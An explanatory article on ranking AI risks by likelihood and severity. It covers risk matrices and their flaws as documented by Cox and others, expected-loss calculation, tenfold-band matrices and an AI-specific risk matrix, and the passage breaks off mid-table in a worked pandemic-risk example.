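# Ranking rare catastrophic AI risks and reporting confidence in the estimates

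## How risks are ranked by likelihood and severity

Risk ranking means ordering possible harms by how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Organisations do it because they lack the money and attention to address every danger at once, and they need a defensible way to choose where to begin. Safety engineers and civil-defence planners have long ranked fires, floods and chemical leaks this way. Governments, researchers and companies now use the same tools to rank harms from artificial intelligence, ranging from biased hiring software to human extinction.

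### The basic terms

Safety engineers share a basic description of risk, which consists of a scenario, the likelihood that it comes about, and its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this description from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. Specialists have never agreed on what the word *risk* means, though. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define the word, which gave up after four years and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly, as Stan Kaplan told the society in 1996 (quoted in the book chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis*).

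*Severity* is how bad the consequences would be, measured in deaths, injuries, money or something harder to count, such as lost privacy. Assessors often group harms of similar severity into a few *severity bands* and treat each band as one category. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, describes European guidelines with four bands for injuries, from harm that first aid can treat to lasting damage or death. A *likelihood band* is a range of probabilities treated as one category. For example, "unlikely" might cover everything below 1%.

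The Society for Risk Analysis' *SRA Glossary* (2020) defines probability, in wording intended to be acceptable to most specialists, as "a measure for representing or expressing uncertainty, variation or beliefs" that follows the rules of the probability calculus. A probability means little unless the event and the period are specified. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained at some time on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain that day is close to certain.

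The same ambiguity affects AI systems. Suppose that one in ten million chatbot conversations leads to serious harm, and that users have a hundred million conversations a year. The probability of serious harm is 0.00001% for a single conversation, but the probability of at least one case in a year is above 99.99% if the conversations are independent. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants a low rating will prefer the first. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking".

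We can be unsure whether something will happen for two reasons. One is chance variation in the world, which engineers call *aleatory uncertainty*. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) traces the term to *alea*, the Latin for a die, and gives the flow of a river over time as an example. The other is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge, either because we have too little data or because we understand the process poorly.

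*Confidence* in a probability estimate is the degree to which evidence and understanding support it. Someone who has tested a die and found it fair gives a six a probability of one in six. Someone handed an unfamiliar die, which may be loaded in any direction, may also say one in six because they have no reason to favour any face. The first person has much better grounds for the estimate. Low probabilities can likewise be estimated with high confidence or with hardly any.

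### Two worries in a bakery, ranked twice

Suppose a bakery owner has two worries. An employee may slip on the wet floor, which has a 40% chance of happening in a given year and would cost about €1,000 in medical bills and lost work. The ovens may also start a fire, which has a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year and would cost €300,000 on average.

The first way to rank them is with a *risk matrix*, a table that assigns a priority level to each combination of a likelihood band and a severity band. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe how to build one, following the international standard IEC 31010. The organisation draws up a scale for likelihood and another for consequences, usually with three to five steps each. The steps can be numbers or words. It then decides which priority each cell receives, and it may attach rules to the priorities, for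 instance that nobody may leave a top-rated risk untreated. The owner's matrix could look like this:

| Chance in one year | Minor (under €5,000) | Moderate (€5,000 to €100,000) | Major (over €100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (over 20%) | Medium | High | High |
| Middling (1% to 20%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Low (under 1%) | Low | Low | Medium |

The slip goes in the top left cell and the fire in the bottom right. The matrix rates both "Medium", so the owner can't use it to rank one above the other.

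Whether the fire and the slip tie depends on the time period. This is why it helps to state a time horizon for the likelihood scale, as Koessler and Schuett advise organisations to do. If the chance of fire stays at 0.5% every year, the chance of at least one fire in thirty years is about 14%, which moves the fire to the middle row and raises its priority to "High". The slip stays at "Medium" because it was already in the top row.

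The second procedure does without bands. The owner multiplies each probability by its harm to get the *expected loss*:

- slip: 0.40 × €1,000 = €400 a year
- fire: 0.005 × €300,000 = €1,500 a year

By this measure the fire is almost four times the bigger problem. (Giving the same rating to risks whose sizes differ greatly is known as *range compression*, one of several faults that critics find in matrices.)

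Where a risk has several possible outcomes, the expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Gasiola and colleagues call this "expected risk" and write it as Σ P(E) × s(E), where P(E) is the probability of an event E, s(E) is its severity, and the sum runs over all the events. The bakery's average fire might be an average of two kinds, a small fire that has a 0.4% chance of happening and costs €50,000, and a ruinous one that has a 0.1% chance and costs €1.3 million. The two products are €200 and €1,300, so the expected loss is again €1,500, and most of it comes from the less likely fire.

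The €1,500 annual fire loss per bakery is an average. Among a thousand similar bakeries, about five burn each year, at a total cost of €1.5 million. An insurer who covers all thousand can plan around that average, but it is a rougher guide for a single owner, who will lose either nothing or far more than €1,500.

To calculate a product, an assessor needs a number for each probability and each harm, with all harms in a common unit. A matrix requires only a band for each, which the assessor can often supply when a precise figure would be guesswork. Managers can also read a matrix quickly. These advantages largely explain why matrices are so common.

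### How AI assessments came to use these tools

Bodies that write rules for AI could use existing general standards instead of inventing a method. The best known is ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's guidelines on risk management. According to its catalogue description, which the Institute for Standardization of Serbia reproduces under *ISO/CD 31000*, it provides a common approach to any type of risk in any industry. The current edition dates from 2018, and a revision had reached the committee draft stage by March 2026. The companion standard on assessment techniques, IEC 31010 from 2019, includes the risk matrix.

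ISO 31000 has also been used to support the second procedure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites it as advice to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, and then to spend effort in proportion to expected harm.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted much of this vocabulary. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and tells organisations to give the highest risks the most urgent attention. NIST also states the assumption behind this borrowing, which is that AI risks, "like risks for other types of technology", can be high or low in probability or impact. NIST is now revising the framework.

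Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes on its *Article 3* page, defines risk as the "combination" of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the ...". The wording comes from product safety. Touzet and colleagues find almost the same sentence in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many standards on the dangers devices pose to their users. The European Union Agency for Railways, in its glossary entry *Risk*, quotes a similar definition from the EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety.

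ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts this focus on an organisation's goals with the AI Act's focus on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The difference matters for catastrophic risks because a company that ranks threats to its own objectives counts no loss greater than that of the company itself, however many people outside it would die. Touzet and colleagues consider ISO 31000 the less relevant of the two traditions for advanced AI on roughly these grounds.

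The Act's definition also leaves the meaning of "combination" unclear. The obvious reading is to multiply probability by severity. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a regulator who set a single threshold for the product could class an extreme harm as minimal risk if its probability was low enough. They describe a severity-first alternative, in which the regulator sorts systems by severity and estimates probabilities only for those above some level of harm. Starting with probability instead would pick out a different set of systems.

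They argue that the Act already puts severity first. With some exceptions, it bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, regardless of how likely harm is in a given case. They infer this from the law's structure, since the Act sets out no method of calculation, and Gasiola and colleagues found none in the Commission's guidelines either.

The Act uses a separate term, "systemic risk", for the most capable general-purpose models. Its definition mentions reach and "reasonably foreseeable" effects but not probability. However, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice requires developers of these models to assess the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk and decide whether its level is acceptable before a major release.

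### Extinction and bias on one matrix

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that were already happening. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggested that the two camps could at least argue on one sheet of paper, and drew a risk matrix for society as a whole. Their text places three of the examples as follows:

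| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI that causes human extinction | Low | Very high |
| Bias and discrimination from data-based AI systems | Extremely high | Lower than extinction |
| Environmental effects of training and running AI in data centres | High | Medium to low, compared with sectors such as construction |

In a table of likelihood and severity, extinction is in the corner for rare, severe risks, and bias is towards the opposite corner, for common, less severe ones. A fire and a slip would be placed in much the same way. Anyone who has to act on such a table will want to know whether a risk's position tells them what to do first, and how sure the person who placed it is.

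The order of bias and extinction depends on how the matrix weights likelihood and consequences, as well as on where each risk sits in it. A symmetrical matrix like the bakery's can give both risks the same priority. Koessler and Schuett reproduce an example from IEC 31010 that gives more weight to likelihood, which would rank bias higher. They suggest that AI companies could instead give more weight to consequences, which would rank extinction higher. Sætra and Danaher add that a risk manager may tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. They note that a company could acknowledge the warning about extinction but tolerate the risk for now.

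Sætra and Danaher say that their placement of the risks is tentative and that a proper analysis might move every item. They rate the likelihood of extinction as "low" without giving a probability or a time period. The same cell could therefore hold a probability of one in a thousand, which means an expected loss of eight million deaths in a world of eight billion people, or one in a billion, which means an expected loss of eight.

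A better-informed assessor might narrow that range, but much of the uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic, meaning that it comes from gaps in knowledge. Touzet and colleagues list several reasons for these gaps: there is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and developers produce the systems by automated optimisation, so they have no complete blueprint of how the systems work. Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommend" risk matrices to companies that aim to build AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks, but they warn that catastrophic risks may be extremely hard to place on a matrix. Where likelihood is too uncertain, they suggest rating society's vulnerability to the harm instead.

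The label "low probability" is disputed for AI catastrophes. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The survey's threshold for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is far below extinction.

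## Why risk matrices misrank rare, extreme risks

The bakery owner's matrix gave the slip and the fire the same rating, although the fire's expected loss was almost four times the slip's. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that the form of the table causes mistakes like this, even when the user knows every probability and loss exactly. By then matrices had spread into counter-terrorism, road building and climate planning, with help from standards bodies, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

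### The colours a consistent matrix must have

Cox asked how to colour a risk matrix so that its ratings agree, at least roughly, with probability multiplied by severity. Red marks the top priority, green the lowest, and yellow everything in between. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the proof with probability and severity both on scales from 0 to 1. The proof rests on three conditions.

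*Weak consistency* requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. Even this modest requirement prevents red and green cells from sharing an edge, which rules out many designs. Risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards across the grid, because a more severe harm needs a lower probability to give the same product. Cell edges are vertical or horizontal, so one of these curves would cross any edge shared by a red and a green cell. Some risks in the green cell would then lie above the curve, making them larger than the risks in the red cell that lie below it.

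The bottom row can't contain a red cell either. Its likelihood band starts at zero, so every cell in the row includes risks with almost no expected loss, however severe the harm would be, and green cells include risks with larger expected losses. The same applies to the left-hand column, where the severity band starts at zero.

*Betweenness* forbids a jump from green to red when likelihood and severity both rise slightly. The bakery's matrix fails this test, although it passes weak consistency (its "High" risks all have expected losses of at least €1,000, and its "Low" risks of at most €1,000). A mishap with a 19% chance of happening and a cost of €4,900 is "Low", while one with a 21% chance and a cost of €5,100 is "High", though the expected loss rises only from €931 to €1,071.

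*Consistent colouring* means that equal risks should get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this because curves of equal risk cut across the cells, so Cox requires it only for the extreme colours, red and green. A cell must be red if the curves through it also pass through other red cells but not through any green ones, and the same rule applies to green with the colours swapped.

If the bands on each axis are equally wide, these conditions leave only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix in three colours and only one way to colour a four-by-four. The four-by-four looks like this:

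| Likelihood | Lowest severity | Second | Third | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Third | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Second | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Lowest | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Every cell in the bottom row, the lowest likelihood band, is green, so a hazard there gets the lowest priority however severe it would be. This is reasonable when severity is measured from 0 to 1, because the product of likelihood and severity in that row is at most 0.25, no more than the smallest product in a red cell.

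Scales for deaths usually end in an open band such as "over 1,000", so the bottom right cell, which holds the least likely and most severe risks, covers expected losses from almost nothing to millions of lives. Some of these risks are larger than many red ones and others are smaller than many green ones, so neither color fits and only yellow is left. A risk manager who colors the cell red to be safe will also give top priority to a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,001 deaths.

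### Worse than a coin toss

A risk matrix reliably ranks two hazards only when it rates one red and the other green. Two red hazards tie, and a yellow hazard may be a larger risk than some red ones or a smaller risk than some green ones. The three-by-three matrix that meets Cox's conditions for a well-designed matrix has one red cell, three yellow and five green. If hazards fall into the nine cells at random, a pair consists of one red and one green about 12% of the time. For the four-by-four matrix that meets the conditions, the figure is 22%. Cox says typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs (for example, less than 10%).

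Results get worse when the severe hazards are the rare ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's argument with a two-by-two matrix. A hazard is "high" if its frequency and severity are both high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" if only one is high. Suppose that frequency falls as severity rises, along the line

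frequency = z − severity.

Suppose each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, and a matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065, and the matrix rates it "medium". A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.40, so its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large, but the matrix rates it "low". In this example, every "medium" hazard has a smaller risk than every "low" one, so someone who relied on the matrix to compare a "medium" hazard with a "low" one would always be wrong, while someone who tossed a coin would be right about half the time.

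In real lists of hazards, severity and frequency tend to be negatively correlated, so the more severe harms are less frequent. Vatanpour and colleagues attribute this to risk management, which has made the most serious accidents rare. Selection probably adds to the correlation, because few people list harms that are both rare and trivial, and an activity that caused frequent catastrophes would not last long. Sætra and Danaher's matrix for AI shows the same pattern.

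When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, hazards lie along a diagonal from frequent and mild to rare and severe, which roughly follows the curves of equal risk. Which hazard is larger then depends on differences within the frequency and severity bands, which the matrix discards. The correlation alone doesn't determine which hazards will be misrated. In Cox's example, the matrix rates the hazards at both ends of the line too high, but where severity has no upper limit, it can rate those at the rare, severe end far too low.

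To test how much this matters with real data, Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, close to the −1 of a perfectly reversed order. Even so, no infection that their matrix rated "medium" had a lower risk than one it rated "low". The matrix did show range compression, since the risks it rated "low" spanned a thousandfold range. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical hazards derived from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that Cox was right in theory but that the practical problem was limited in this case. The test was mild, however, because blood services had already worked on the worst dangers and the data contained no high or very high risks.

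### Three risks on a five-by-five matrix

Suppose a national agency sorts its risks for the coming year into the bands below. It scores each risk from 1 to 25 by multiplying the row number for likelihood by the column number for severity.

| Number | Likelihood (row) | Deaths (column) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | 1–9 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 10–49 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 50–199 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 200–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

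Three risks are on the agency's list:

| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 in 2,000 | 1 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | 500,000 |
| C | 30% | 20 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 |

C ranks first, with twice B's score, although B's expected deaths are more than 80,000 times C's. A and B tie, although B's expected deaths are 500,000 times A's. Other small risks can also outrank B, because no cell in the bottom row scores more than 5, and 15 of the 25 cells score higher. For example, a 0.2% chance of 50 deaths (0.1 expected deaths) scores 6.

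Errors of this size come from the open-ended bands. In the centre of the matrix, where both bands have limits, a cell covering chances of 1–5% and tolls of 50–199 contains risks with between 0.5 and about 10 expected deaths, a twentyfold range. In the cell for rare catastrophes, both bands are open-ended. "Over 1,000 deaths" covers A's 2,000, B's billion and the death of everyone alive, and "under 0.1%", like the "low" likelihood that Sætra and Danaher gave extinction, has no lower limit. Expected deaths in this cell therefore range from practically zero to eight million.

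A likelihood scale whose top band has no upper limit can also misrank risks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that releases an ounce five times an hour and one that releases ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency band. The ten-pound leak then gets the higher rating because each release is larger, even though the one-ounce leak releases more fuel in total, 52.5 pounds a week.

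No scoring rule that gives each cell a single score can put A, B and C in the right order. By expected deaths, the order is B, C, A, but A and B share a cell, so they get the same score and C cannot rank between them.

Koessler and Schuett's suggestion that AI companies give consequences more weight runs into this problem. A US Army matrix, which Wall (2011) reproduces in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, does something similar. Each cell's score is 0.4 times the likelihood number plus 0.6 times the consequence number, and Wall notes that nobody explains the choice of weights. Under that formula, A and B score 3.4 and C scores 3.2. B now rightly outranks C, but A also outranks C despite having a sixth of its expected deaths.

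### Rankings that change with the scoring

Oil companies rank drilling hazards with matrices much like the agency's. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, reviewed 30 of the industry's technical papers recommending the method and found that every one broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a yellow cell could hold a larger expected loss than the red ones. In their example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is rated yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million, while the largest expected loss shown in red is $11.25 million.

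They also rework an example from the trade press, in which a well loses fluid during drilling. Three things may follow: severe losses of drilling fluid, a well-control problem, or a blowout. The matrix numbers each scale from 1 to 6, with 6 the worst. Five of the 30 papers number their scales the other way round, so that 1 is the worst and the smallest product gets the top priority. Both conventions are easy to apply to the same three outcomes:

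| Outcome | Likelihood | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranked first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

The blowout moves from last place to first even though nothing about the well has changed. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Bratvold asked in a talk whether such a technique would stand up in court.

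The top loss band is also open-ended here, so it includes both a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP. At a probability of 5%, a $50 billion loss has an expected value of $2.5 billion, while the expected loss from each of the other two outcomes can't exceed $2 million.

The boundaries between bands are arbitrary too. Thomas and his co-authors kept the first band on each axis fixed and widened or narrowed the others with a single multiplier. JPT's summary of their work, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, reports that the order of the risks changed with the multiplier under most of the scoring arrangements they tried. The national agency's ranking also depends on where the bands end. If its lowest likelihood band ended at 0.04% instead of 0.1%, A and B would move up a row, score 10 and tie with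 C.

The agency could also add the row and column numbers instead of multiplying them, but this can change the ranking. For example, a 2% chance of 20 deaths (0.4 expected deaths) belongs in row 3 and column 2. Multiplying gives it a score of 6, above B's 5, but adding gives it 5, below B's 6. This contradicts the claim in *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017), a defence of the method, that the two give the same functional results when someone prioritises risks.

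Splitting a risk into several entries can also lower its score, so an organisation that wants its risk register to look less alarming can list causes separately. If ten separate causes each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a billion people, the agency can list them as ten risks that each score 5. Listed as a single risk, they have a chance of about 0.5% and a score of 10.

### What readers get out of a matrix

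All of these problems would affect even a perfectly careful reader. Actual readers can also misread the scales, because the steps on each axis look equal on the page, although on most matrices each step stands for a multiple of the one before.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials run at the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication in Cambridge. The trials used the likelihood bands of Britain's National Risk Register, which run from under 0.2% to over 25% in fivefold steps. In the first trial, 1,426 people, representative of the British population by age and sex, saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four forms. They then answered 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which of two had fallen more in likelihood.

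| Form | Average correct answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix with cells that grow towards the severe, likely corner | 7.75 |
| Short paragraph of text | 7.21 |

Only the matrix with growing cells did better than the paragraph by a statistically significant margin, which was small. The standard matrix did no better than the paragraph.

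For the second trial, the researchers recruited 1,273 new people and tested twelve versions, which varied the format (standard matrix, growing cells or text), the numbering of the bands (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625) and where the bands were explained (in a separate key or on the axes). The numbering made by far the biggest difference. People who saw 1 to 625 averaged 10.39 correct answers, against 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5. They still did better when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the new numbers off the axis. People averaged 9.28 with growing cells and 9.11 with standard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

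*Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet on the project by Sutherland and Protopopescu, gives scores of 7 out of 18 for the usual design and 11 for one that combines the new numbers with growing cells. It says the 2020 edition of the National Risk Register used this shape. It also describes a study of colour, then still under review, in which people favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour into another. Highly numerate people, who are the most likely to work with matrices, showed this bias most. The leaflet advises against using colour when the aim is to inform.

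The participants were members of the public who looked at one or two flood risks at a time. Few had used a matrix before, and for those who had, the first trial found no effect of the design. Professionals with a full register might do better or worse. The trials measured whether people can read the bands, but someone who reads them perfectly still can't tell A from B. Better numbering even widens C's lead. If both axes run from 1 to 625, the product is 625 for A and B and 3,125 for C, which is five times as much instead of twice.

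### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot, who helped build software for making risk matrices, thinks their critics expect too much of them. In his view, a matrix quickly sorts a long list into risks that need attention now and risks that can wait, in a form that a group can understand and debate. He says it hardly matters whether a risk ranks third or fourth, and that managers should also use other tools and weigh the costs and benefits of each measure before making the final decision.

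This is a good answer for many lists. An employer comparing trips, burns and strained backs faces harms that differ by a factor of a hundred or so, and a mistake about their order matters little. But if the agency passes on everything that scores 10 or more, C goes to the managers and B does not, so the matrix fails at screening, which is what Talbot recommends it for.

Matrices are quick to use, which is a real advantage when nobody has figures, but they still rely on expert judgement. Someone has to judge that B's probability is below 0.1%, and that judgement comes from the same experts, with the same weaknesses, as a numerical estimate would. Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities below about 5% as zero, and three of the agency's five likelihood bands lie below 5%. In *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, Smith (2009) found from industry data that assessors' likelihood ratings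 cluster towards the middle of the scale and that their consequence ratings run too high. Wall quotes and disputes the common defence that matrices are the only option when data are "scarce or nonexistent". Wall would rather have the experts help build a quantitative model, as geologists and engineers can for earthquake damage, though this is much harder for an event without precedent.

Talbot also objects that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random hazards. With the agency's own figures, however, multiplying each risk's probability by its loss does rank A, B and C correctly. Those figures may be wrong, but C would be the larger risk only if B's true probability were below 6 in a billion, more than 80,000 times lower than the estimate. Errors that large are possible for events nobody has seen, though a matrix does not protect against them.

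The strongest defence of using a matrix for B is that it prompts discussion. The agency's staff may well ask, while filling it in, how far above 1,000 the deaths could go, and the answer will alarm them. They then need to record that answer elsewhere, because the matrix keeps only the score of 5. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly would keep matrices to start conversations about priorities, but they warn against letting the result become the decision. Talbot's advice to rate a hazard's worst *credible* outcome instead of its worst possible one could even stop that conversation early, because a group that doesn't find a billion deaths credible will never enter B in the matrix.

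He emphasizes definitions most. He expects independent teams to reach similar ratings if each risk and each band is described precisely, and he may well be right. But the agency's bands are already precise, and teams with the same estimates would all arrive at 5, 5 and 10, which puts the risks in the wrong order. B will share a cell with A until someone divides the band above 1,000 deaths, for example into tenfold steps.

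## Matrices with tenfold bands and national risk registers

When a risk matrix doesn't separate A from B, the usual fix is to give it logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or the harm by a fixed factor. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, describes such a matrix and argues that it separates hazards of very different sizes better than one with evenly spaced bands.

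### Adding the band numbers

A factor of ten is convenient because the base-10 logarithm of a number counts its tenfold steps above one. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and that of a million is 6. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition:

log(probability × deaths) = log(probability) + log(deaths)

If every likelihood and impact band spans a factor of ten, the band numbers are rough logarithms, and adding a risk's likelihood and impact numbers gives a rough logarithm of its expected loss.

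Suppose the national agency redraws its matrix this way. It needs ten columns to cover outcomes from one death to the death of everyone alive. Column 1 is for 1–9 deaths, column 2 is for 10–99, and so on up to column 10 for a billion or more. Nine rows cover the likelihoods, from row 1 for chances of around one in a billion up to row 9 for chances of 10% or more.

| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Row + column | Expected deaths |
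|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 in 2,000 | 1 billion | 6 + 10 = 16 | 500,000 |
| C | 30% | 20 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 6 |
| A | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 1 |

The order is now right, and the gaps between scores roughly reflect the ratios between the risks. B leads C by five points, which corresponds to a ratio of about 100,000, and the true ratio is about 83,000. The agency must add the numbers, though, because multiplying them gives 60 for B, 24 for A and 18 for C, which wrongly puts A above C again.

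With this numbering, the sum minus 10 is the base-10 logarithm of the expected deaths, to within one, so a sum of 16 means a million expected deaths, give or take a factor of ten. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, uses the same idea in a matrix where assessors add a frequency index to a severity index. The Ministry of Defence reproduces this matrix in *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for British defence projects.

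Each cell still has considerable range compression, because it can hold risks whose expected deaths differ almost a hundredfold. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths means 10 expected deaths and a 9.9% chance of 9,900 deaths means about 980, yet both belong in row 8 and column 4. The Ministry of Defence also gives a hundredfold range for a single cell and therefore calls the matrix a coarse tool.

A risk that scores one point higher than another can also have the smaller expected loss. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths (100 expected deaths) scores 13, while a 9% chance of 9,000 deaths (810 expected deaths) scores 12. A risk that scores at least two points higher always has the larger expected loss, provided that the estimates are right and every band has both an upper and a lower limit.

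The likelihood scale has to end somewhere, but an open-ended bottom row does little harm if its upper limit is low enough. If the agency uses row 1 for every chance below one in 100 million, no risk in that row can exceed about 80 expected deaths, because only about eight billion people are alive. Under the old scale, a risk in the "under 0.1%" row could reach about eight million expected deaths.

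This arithmetic does not account for uncertainty in the estimates. The Ministry of Defence suggests drawing a risk with error bars instead of as a single point. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, a review of such proposals, notes that the problem has attracted relatively little research. Error bars can be very useful on a tenfold scale. If the agency thinks B's likelihood could be anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 200,000, B's score ranges from 14 to 17. Even the lowest score is above C's 11, so the agency can rank B first although its probability is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

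### A matrix for AI systems

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers AI developers and regulators a matrix with tenfold likelihood bands. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from spaceflight and nuclear power in which engineers trace the chains of events that could end in harm and estimate the chance of each step. The matrix uses bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would look more precise than it is.

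The likelihood levels run from LL-8, for chances of 1 in 10 or more, down in tenfold steps to LL-1, for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. LL-0 is for events such as the invention of a perpetual-motion machine. The six harm severity levels run from one death (HSL-1) to 500 million or more (HSL-6). The severity scale also has thresholds or examples for money, jobs, the environment and social order, so assessors can place harms that don't kill anyone.

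The severity bands are wider than tenfold, and they widen as the harm grows. The lowest covers a factor of about 20 and the fifth a factor of more than 140. Wisakanto and colleagues get the limits by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55 and so on), to reflect how harm from AI might cascade through society. Simple addition no longer works with such bands, so the team uses a table that assigns each combination a risk level from 0 to 9:

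| Severity (deaths) / likelihood (lower limit) | LL-8 (1 in 10) | LL-7 (1 in 100) | LL-6 (1 in 1,000) | LL-5 (1 in 10,000) | LL-4 (1 in 100,000) | LL-3 (1 in 1 million) | LL-2 (1 in 10 million) | LL-1 (1 in 100 million) | LL-0 (under 1 in 1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-6 (500 million or more) | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| HSL-5 (from 3.5 million) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
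| HSL-4 (from 40,000) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| HSL-3 (from 700) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HSL-2 (from 20) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HSL-1 (from 1) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agency's three risks come out in the right order here, with B at level 8, C at 5 and A at 4. The top severity band is also fairly narrow in practice. It covers both a disaster that kills 500 million people and extinction, which differ by a factor of only about 16, counting only people now alive.

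Each likelihood level comes with everyday examples for assessors who have no feel for such odds, but some examples are at the wrong level. The chance of rolling a double six three times in a row is 1 in 46,656, which belongs in LL-4, but the team lists it under LL-6. It also reverses two poker hands, placing four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200) a level below a straight flush (about 1 in 65,000). Anyone can calculate these odds exactly, yet they ended up one or two levels off, so an estimate for an AI catastrophe could easily be misplaced too.

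### Moving one scenario up and down

Suppose someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic kills a billion people within five years. Wisakanto and colleagues advise splitting a scenario like this into steps. An assessor might put the chance that a model has the necessary ability at 50%, the chance that someone then misuses it at 2%, and the chance that the misuse leads to such a pandemic at 5%. These invented figures multiply to 1 in 2,000, which is LL-5. Fault trees and similar methods handle more complicated chains. The table below shifts the likelihood by one and two levels in each direction.

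| Likelihood | Level | Risk level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | LL-7 | 9 | 50 million |
| 1 in 200 | LL-6 | 8 | 5 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | LL-5 | 8 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | LL-4 | 7 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | LL-3 | 7 | 5,000 |

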